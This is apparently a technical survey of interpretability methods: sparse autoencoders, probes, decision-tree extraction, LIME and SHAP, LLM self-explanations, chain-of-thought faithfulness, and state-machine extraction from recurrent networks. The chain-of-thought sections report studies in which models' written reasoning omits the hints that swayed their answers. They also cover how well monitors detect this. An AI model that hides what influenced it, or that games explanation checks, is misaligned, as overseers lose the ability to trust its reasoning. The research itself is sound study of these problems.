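All the lenses describe activations in terms of output tokens, and a probe needs someone to name a property first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the directions the network itself uses, without output tokens or named properties. Principal component analysis also needs no labels, but its components are at right angles, so there can be at most as many of them as hidden units. A network may represent far more properties than it has hidden units if only a few occur at a time.

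A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer. It turns an activation vector x into a long list z, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

z = ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of z is the strength with which that feature is active. Training minimizes

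L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for active features, and λ sets the price.

Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the vector (2, 2) from the first two with strengths of 2 and 2, or from the third alone with a strength of about 2.8. Both reconstructions are nearly exact, but with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.40 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z.

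In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders at a typical scale on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Training each one took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and used 500 million tokens of text. A language model then read the passages on which a feature was most active and wrote a short description of the feature.

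*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares the methods on a network for physics data. The tenth principal component combined two kinds of detector activity that the sparse autoencoder assigned to separate features. However, a linear probe on the activations predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single autoencoder feature passed the validation tests for that task.

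### Comparisons with plain probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a network uses, a probe built from a few of their features should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

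For each task, a logistic regression was trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which worked on the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

When many methods are compared on many tasks, some autoencoder probe will always do best on some task by luck. The team therefore asked whether a researcher who chooses the best method for each task using validation data gets better results on new test data when the options include autoencoder probes.

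Under normal conditions, an autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having the option to choose one slightly reduced the average test score. The option made no meaningful difference when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. In two further tests, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did worse on average when they mislabelled up to half of the training examples, and often when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

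A feature's description can fit the examples it was based on but still be broader than what the feature detects. For example, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. The earlier study had used each feature's maximum over a whole text, not only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage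 came from a comparison with probes that could not.

Other studies have reported better results for autoencoder probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against treating this as a contradiction, because the studies use different activations, features, classifiers and baselines, and no one has determined which of these differences matters.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of these uncertainties by creating artificial activations from sums of known directions, so extracted features can be compared with the correct ones. Logistic regression probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The comparison is unfair to the autoencoder, which never gets the labels that the probes learn from, but it shows that the autoencoder's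 errors are not due to information missing from the activations.

### Random parts in a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a sparse autoencoder would score if some of its parts were random, a more basic question that closely resembles Bullinaria's. In one version, they fixed the directions in W_dec at random values and trained the rest. In a second, they instead fixed the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active, at random values. In a third, they let the directions in W_dec move only within about 37° of their random starting points.

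For one common type of autoencoder, the third version scored almost as well as full training:

| | Limited movement | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is a serious problem for the scores. It is weaker evidence that the features are arbitrary, since in a space with 2,304 dimensions, training can change what a direction represents a great deal while keeping it within 37° of its starting point. The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With fixed directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. On detecting concepts, however, fixed random directions matched full training at one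 setting, both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, just as 300 hidden units could separate random groups of words.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

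### Known and unknown concepts

Results like these have changed research priorities. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. It also describes a second large comparison, by Wu and colleagues, in which logistic regression and asking a language model both detected 500 known concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and further training were also better than the autoencoder at making a model talk about a chosen concept.

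Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that the tests evaluated sparse autoencoders on the wrong use. In every negative test, the researchers chose the concept in advance. An imperfect reconstruction of the activations cannot contain more information about that concept than the activations themselves, so a good probe should outperform a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are more valuable when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they provide a list to search.

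In one example, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related kind of sparse model to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. Interventions on the activations supported this. A probe could also have detected "rabbit", but only if someone had thought to train one for that word.

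Peng and colleagues add that discoveries are easier to check than classifications. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test the claim without the autoencoder. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines is a poor detector but may still lead to a correct hypothesis.

The argument is convincing for positive findings, but Kantamneni and colleagues give a reason not to credit those findings to the autoencoder too quickly. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, they used a feature that was active on punctuation to discover that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that ordinary logistic regression, applied to a large body of text, was also most active on punctuation. They used another feature to find sentences with wrong labels in a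 standard grammar dataset. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the autoencoder did add something here, because the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

However, a researcher who finds no signs of bias or deception among a model's features has learned something only if the list of features is reasonably complete. In the artificial tests, the missing directions were the rare ones. A rare but harmful behaviour could depend on such a direction. The first principal components of Bullinaria's network similarly left out the exceptions.

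## What can be learned from outputs alone?

Output-based methods only need someone to run the network and share its outputs, whereas the methods described so far need a copy of the network to read its weights or hidden activations.

### The order in which a network learns

The usual way to follow training is to plot the total error over time. Wermter's dynamic learning analysis instead plots the error on each of the 76 words at several points in training. The error on a word is the distance between the network's three outputs and the correct ones. Before training, every output is close to 0.5 and every correct value is 0 or 1, so the expected error is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.87. The first plot shows roughly this value for all words. After that, the words separate in the order already familiar from the weight diagrams, with an additional stage at 3,000 steps:

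| Training steps | Words with the right label |
|---|---|
| 100 | noun groups |
| 600 | noun groups and verb groups |
| 3,000 | all except three words in prepositional groups |
| 150,000 | all 76 |

The network learned common labels first, then labels that depend on earlier words, and finally exceptions. Wermter calls this conservative lazy learning, because the network learned harder patterns only when the easier ones no longer reduced its error much. Most of this progression is not visible in the total error curve. Learning looks nearly over between about 70,000 and 140,000 steps, but then the error drops again.

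Wermter judges that the method takes little computation, is easy to interpret and suits other kinds of network. He rates it low for recurrent networks because it shows when the network began to label prepositional groups correctly, but not how it remembers the preposition. It also requires copies of the network from different stages of training, or errors recorded during training, so it does not work on a finished network alone. He describes a single training run on 15 sentences, so the order of learning might be partly different with another random start.

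### Fitting a decision tree to the answers

A finished network can still label new examples, and Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN uses those labels to grow a decision tree that imitates it:

1. Replace the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Choose the end point of the tree where another question could improve fidelity most. The program ranks end points by the share of inputs that reach them, multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. An end point with 50% of the inputs and 5% disagreement scores 0.025, and one with 10% of the inputs and 40% disagreement scores 0.04, so the smaller one comes first.
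3. Generate new examples that would reach this point, and have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 to work with.
4. Find the question that best separates the network's answers. The program starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, so a question can take the form "are at least 2 of these 3 conditions true?"
5. Stop at an end point when nearly all examples there get the same answer from the network. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

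TREPAN's main advantage over learning a tree from the data is that it can get as many labelled examples as it needs from the network. One of the test problems was to predict the party of members of Congress from 435 voting records. If a full tree with 15 questions were learned from those records alone, each of the eight questions in the bottom row would be chosen using only about 50 records.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the true labels:

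| | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 questions | TREPAN questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting records | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On all four problems, a tree trained on the network's answers predicted the true labels better than one trained directly on those labels, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also have fewer questions, but this overstates how readable they are, because one question can contain several conditions. Its promoter trees have about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2).

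The generated examples may be a weakness, because TREPAN picks each input's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, and so ignores which values go together. The promoter trees stopped at about nine questions on average, well short of the limit, which suggests that at many end points the network classified nearly all the generated DNA the same way. On real DNA, the trees and the networks disagreed in 14% of cases. The artificial sequences may have been too unlike real ones to show where the network's classification changes.

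Using a network's weights does not guarantee higher fidelity than using its outputs alone. *Comparing Methods to Extract the Knowledge from Neural Networks* (Fuller and Wilson, 2005) used 30,000 artificial bank records to test two programs that use the weights to extract rules. The rules from one program matched its network on about 90% of test cases, and those from the other, DIMLP, on more than 99.9%. But DIMLP works only with a special kind of network, whose first hidden layer has outputs that change in steps instead of smoothly. When the correct answers followed a simple linear formula, DIMLP's rules almost perfectly described a network that was 81% accurate, compared with 96% for the ordinary one.

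### Explaining a single answer

A tree that covers every input has to leave out detail. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call such a description global, and distinguish it from a local explanation, which explains the answer to one input. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for local explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as simple models that learn to predict a complex model's behaviour close to one input.

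LIME changes the input in many ways, runs the network on each variant z, and fits a linear model g to the outputs f(z) by minimizing

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

g(z) = a + Σᵢ bᵢ zᵢ

Here π(z) is larger for variants that are closer to the original, and each b shows how strongly an input raises or lowers the output. The result depends on what counts as close. Suppose the output is the absolute value of a single input x, and we want to explain it at x = 1. The best line has a slope of 1 if the variants are at 0.5 and 1.5, but 0.25 if they are at −3 and 5. Both slopes are correct for their own neighbourhood, but a reader cannot tell from the slope alone which neighbourhood the program used. LIME also draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different slopes.

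SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The members are the network's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between its output for the actual inputs and its output for baseline inputs. SHAP changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

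The tiny network from the beginning gives an output of 0.72 for (1, 0), its only yes. Take (0, 1), with an output of 0.08, as the baseline:

- If input 1 changes first, the output goes from 0.08 to 0.28. Changing input 2 then takes it to 0.72. The effects are 0.20 for input 1 and 0.44 for input 2.
- If input 2 changes first, the output goes from 0.08 to 0.32, and then to 0.72. The effects are 0.24 for input 2 and 0.40 for input 1.

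The averages are 0.30 for input 1 and 0.34 for input 2. They add up to 0.64, which is exactly the difference between the two outputs. This always holds for Shapley values and is one of their main attractions. But a different baseline gives a different explanation of the same answer:

| Baseline | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.44 |

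Someone who sees only the middle row would conclude that input 2 did not contribute to the yes. Averaging over many baselines produces a single explanation, but that explanation depends on which inputs serve as baselines. Sampling also makes the result less stable, because with many inputs a program has to estimate the averages from only some of the possible combinations. Taking more samples makes the estimate steadier but does not determine which baseline to use.

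Both methods give each input a single number, which can hide how inputs work together. Suppose a network returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Going from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), whichever input is turned on first adds 1 to the output, and the other subtracts 1. Averaged over both orders, each input's Shapley value is 0, the same as for an input that the network ignores. Mayne and colleagues note that researchers have proposed non-linear versions for this reason.

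Local explanations can reveal a mistake that a fidelity figure does not show. In the mushroom example, a rule about cap colour had a fidelity of 90% although the network used only smell. When either method changes only the colour, the output stays the same, so colour gets a value of 0. But this requires running the network on unusual mushrooms, such as one with a red cap and no smell, and a network may treat unusual inputs differently from real ones. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a system that scores real applications by postcode but recognizes artificial ones and scores them by income. The explanations would then mostly attribute its decisions to income.

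### Asking a language model to explain itself

A language model can describe its own reasons in words. Mayne and colleagues tested whether this helps anyone predict what the model will do. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second language model then has to predict the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

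gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06/0.30 = 20%.

The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved predictions of its answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of the predicting models to the wrong answer.

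To test whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that an outsider lacks, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Some self-knowledge seems to be involved, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply.

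Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, although it is closer to fidelity. They took the varied cases from real data to keep them realistic, so properties that usually occur together mostly stay together. An explanation that names the wrong property can therefore still score well, as the rule about cap colour would have. Even so, many users want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

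### Reading the written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treat these steps as a way to interpret the model.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint when it had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, led a model to rely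 more on hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including one that cited a Stanford professor and one that put the answer in a hidden-looking tag. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained little of the difference between models.

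A second procedure first searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models. Its results were often very different:

| Source of the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer tag in the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
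| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often did not classify this as acknowledging that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer. How often the models appear to acknowledge that influence therefore depends heavily on the judge. The wording of the hints may also matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, and Young lists more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model as likely reasons.

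Young also found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models suppress what they have recognized. This interpretation seems too strong, since a final answer to a multiple-choice question may give hardly any reasons. But a user who sees only the final answer gets much less information.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds evidence of unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length do better, but are still sometimes unfaithful.

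### When written reasoning is informative

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still influence the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any explanation in words must leave things out, so the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In the three small models they tested, the reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. They then replaced failed reasoning with three dots. With a professor's hint, this changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. In those cases, the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the professor.

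They also sampled each model's reasoning many times. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor's hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts on a question has a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 16, but a user normally reads only one attempt. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint.

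The strongest favourable result is in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR points out that a clue like "the answer is A" requires no working out, so a model can use it without writing about it. Its researchers therefore wrote clues that take some effort to use, such as one that gives the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. They paired these clues with difficult mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that it had almost certainly used the clue.

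Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing out steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. But this criterion is lenient. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, passes because it shows the necessary calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models often failed even on complex clues.

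The calculation may be enough for monitoring. A language model given the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. False alarms would still be a problem if the behaviour were rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would probably find all 10 but also flag about 380 others. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led the models to mention clues more often.

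In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions without using hints. They cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at various points and made the model answer immediately. They also gave the unfinished text to another language model to check whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet. On MMLU, a test that relies mostly on recall, the models could usually give their final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it, so the rest of the reasoning was largely performative.

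On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near the level of guessing and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured how differently the forced answers and the reader's predictions improved as more text became available, where 0 means that they improved at the same rate:

| | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
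| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

Probes on the hidden activations showed the same pattern, so in this case a method that uses only outputs led to much the same conclusion as one that uses activations. The probes also showed that passages in which a model backtracks or expresses a sudden realization occurred almost only in responses where the expected answer changed a lot. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they did not consistently occur at the moment of the change.

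Together with METR's results, this suggests that written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. The text is much less trustworthy as evidence of why a model gave a particular answer to an easy question, or whether a simple cue swayed it.

### Access and cost

The best argument for output-based methods is that they work where the others cannot. Outsiders have no access to the weights of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, but Mayne and colleagues could give these models the same test as open ones. Output-based methods also don't depend on a particular architecture. One of Young's 12 models combines a transformer with Mamba, a recurrent design, and needed no special treatment. TREPAN requires a fixed list of inputs, but other programs can learn a state machine for a recurrent network by querying it with sequences. Carefully chosen questions can sometimes reveal knowledge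 that a model was trained to conceal.

The cost of studying a model's outputs depends on the number of runs and the cost of each run, which is higher for larger models. Young's study took 41,832 runs, and having Claude Sonnet 4 judge the influenced cases cost $48.99. In contrast, a sparse autoencoder or a parameter decomposition has to be trained again for each new model.

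## How is a recurrent network turned into a state machine?

In Wermter's phrase-labelling network, the label of "the" depends on whether "in" came before it. A state machine shows how the network keeps track of this by recording how each word changes the network's internal state, which neither the weight diagram nor the cluster tree does.

### Moore machines

A Moore machine consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of states and two functions:

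next state = fₛ(input, current state)

output = fₒ(state)

At each step, a Moore machine reads an input, moves to the next state and gives that state's output. A Mealy machine's output also depends directly on the input, but every Moore machine has an equivalent Mealy machine, and vice versa. Both are transducers, because they give an output at every step. An acceptor only determines whether a whole sequence belongs to a language, by ending in an accepting or rejecting state.

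Wermter's plot of principal components lists all 76 words of his training data, which is enough to build a machine for the task by hand. Four states suffice:

| State | Output | Noun | Verb | Adverb | Adjective | Preposition | Determiner | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | noun group | A | B | C | A | C | A | A |
| B | verb group | A | B | – | – | C | A | A |
| C | prepositional group | D | – | D | C | – | C | – |
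| D | prepositional group | – | B | A | – | – | A | – |

The machine starts each sentence in state A. A dash marks a combination that does not occur in the data. For "I thought in the next week", the machine goes through A, B, C, C, C and D. For "That is the Thursday after Easter", it goes through A, B, A, A, C and D. The word "the" keeps the machine in C after "in", but takes it from B to A after "is".

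The machine needs more than three states, even though there are only three labels. One training sentence, apparently translated word for word from German, is "Should we in March a other date fix". The determiner "a" starts a noun group right after the prepositional group "in March", whereas "the" in "in the next week" continues the prepositional group. The machine has to keep track of whether the prepositional group already has its noun, which is the difference between C and D.

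This machine comes from the data alone, so it doesn't show how the network solves the task. But the network has the same form, because its hidden layer computes fₛ and its output layer computes fₒ. Unlike the machine, the network has infinitely many possible states, because a hidden activation can take any value between 0 and 1. Extracting a machine from the network means replacing these with a finite number of states.

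### The general procedure

According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, most methods since the early 1990s follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record the hidden vector after every input.
2. Divide the space of hidden vectors into cells, and treat each cell as a state.
3. For each cell and each input, record which cell comes next.
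4. Merge equivalent states, meaning states that give the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. A standard algorithm does this and always finds the smallest equivalent machine.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Suppose that when the network reads a 0 in cell 3, it moves 40 times to cell 5 and twice to cell 6. The network is deterministic, so cell 3 must contain hidden vectors that lead to different cells. A program can keep only the more frequent move, as Wang and colleagues do, but the state machine is then wrong in the other two cases.

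Kolen argued in 1994 that this problem could undermine the whole approach. In some recurrent networks, a tiny difference between two hidden vectors grows with every step, so two vectors that start in the same cell can end up far apart, however small the cell is.

### Eight states for the phrase-labelling network

Wermter divided the space simply, by rounding each hidden activation to 0 or 1. His network has three hidden units, so each hidden vector is a point in a cube, and rounding moves it to the nearest corner. This gives 2³ = 8 states, from 000 to 111. He rounded the outputs to one of the three labels in a similar way, then drew an arrow for each transition between states that occurred in the training data. An arrow marked "d:ng", for example, means that the input was a determiner and the output a noun group.

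For "That is the Thursday after Easter", the machine begins in a separate start state:

| Word | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| That | pronoun | noun group |
| is | verb | verb group |
| the | determiner | noun group |
| Thursday | noun | noun group |
| after | preposition | prepositional group |
| Easter | noun | prepositional group |

"Thursday" and "Easter" are both nouns, so the network receives the same input for both. It gives them different labels because it is in a different state when each arrives. (The caption of the diagram puts "Easter" in a noun group, but the text and the training data put it in a prepositional group.)

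Wermter found that moves into state 100, in which only the first hidden unit is on, are mainly responsible for the prepositional-group labels, while moves into 010 and 000 are mainly responsible for the verb-group labels. This fits the weight diagram, in which the first hidden unit mattered mainly for prepositional groups and the second for verb groups.

Wermter reports no fidelity figure, so the paper doesn't show how often the machine would give the network's answer on new sentences. He also doesn't report whether any corner contains hidden vectors with different labels. If one does, the state doesn't determine the output, and the result is not strictly a Moore machine. He points out that mapping the vectors to fewer states would give a simpler but less detailed machine.

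Rounding is practical only for very small networks. With 300 hidden units, the number in Bullinaria's reading network, it would allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A program would record only the states the network visited, but if nearly every vector became a separate state, the machine would be little more than a copy of the data.

### Dividing the space into a grid

Most research on this problem uses artificial languages because the correct machine is known, so researchers can compare the extracted one with it. Wermter, whose own data came from real conversations, objects that strings generated by a state machine already contain the kind of regularity the extraction is supposed to discover.

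Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, generated strings of 0s and 1s from a random machine with ten states and trained networks to accept or reject them. They used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input:

Hᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Hⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

Only one input is on at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix for computing the next hidden vector from the current one.

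Their program divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells for N units, but it examines only the cells the network reaches. It starts from the network's initial hidden vector, feeds in each symbol and makes a new state whenever the network reaches a new cell. If the network returns to a known cell, the program only adds an arrow. The first vector to reach a cell stands for the whole cell, and the search ends when no new cells appear.

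In the worked example, a network with two hidden units accepts strings that do not contain three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search reached six of them. Merging equivalent states makes the machine smaller, since this language needs only four. Three are for strings that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is for strings that already contain three in a row.

Different values of q can produce different machines from the same network, and several of them may classify all the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles proposed trying q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keeping the first machine that makes no errors on the training strings. In their experiments, this machine always had the fewest states.

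They tested the rule on 25 networks for each of five training sets. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols, compared with the original ten-state machine:

| Training strings | Network | Machine chosen by the rule | Other machines with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
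| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 300 or more training strings, the chosen machine was clearly better than the others and much better than the network it came from. Omlin and Giles explain that the network's internal states become less stable as strings get longer. Small deviations can build up over hundreds of steps, whereas a machine returns to an exact state after every symbol.

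But the rule selects for accuracy rather than fidelity to the network. The network and the chosen machine must have disagreed on at least 4.57% of the strings in the first row and at least 13.5% in the third, because their error rates differ by those amounts. The rule is useful for discovering the original language. A less accurate machine would be more useful for learning where the network fails if it reproduced more of the network's errors, but Omlin and Giles did not measure this.

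### Clusters instead of a grid

A grid quickly becomes impractical as hidden units are added, so Wang and colleagues used k-means clustering instead. They trained second-order networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages of 0s and 1s. Grammar 1 allows only 1s, grammar 4 forbids three 0s in a row, and grammar 5 requires an even number of each symbol.

To test Kolen's objection, they trained ten networks per grammar, each with different random starting activations, and extracted a machine from each network at every cluster count from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the 130 extractions per grammar produced a machine that made no errors on the test strings, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Many extractions failed because they used too few clusters. For example, the correct machine for grammar 3 has five states, so three clusters cannot represent it.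 With enough clusters, the starting activations made little difference.

Wang and colleagues also found that some machines did much better on long strings than the networks they were extracted from. One network for grammar 4 classified all the short test strings correctly but only 0.8% of strings with 200 symbols. Nearly all random strings of that length contain three 0s in a row, which the grammar forbids, so the network must have wrongly accepted almost all of them. The machine extracted from this network classified every long string correctly.

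They see this as a possible way to improve how networks handle long sequences. But the machine fails to describe the network's behavior on these strings. The machine was always right and the network was right only 0.8% of the time, so the machine's fidelity, meaning how often it agreed with the network, was 0.8%.

The results also depend on the type of network. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested several common types on the same seven grammars. For most types, extraction worked well on the simpler grammars but less well as the grammars became more complex. Only certain types gave satisfactory results on the most complex grammars.

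### Splitting states by what they do

Grids and k-means both group hidden vectors by position. In Bullinaria's reading network, this put "give" next to "gibe" even though the network pronounced them differently. Jacobsson developed a program called CrySSMEx that groups vectors by their effects instead. In outline, it works like this:

1. Put all hidden vectors in one state.
2. Look for states that are ambiguous, either because their vectors lead to different outputs or because the same input takes them to different next states.
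3. Split each ambiguous state so that vectors with different effects are separated.
4. Merge states if nothing in the recorded data shows a difference between their future outputs.
5. Repeat until every input leads from each state to exactly one next state.

Two vectors can be very close together and belong to different states, or far apart and belong to the same one. The user does not have to choose a number of intervals or clusters. While ambiguity remains, the machine gives each move between states a probability based on how often it occurred.

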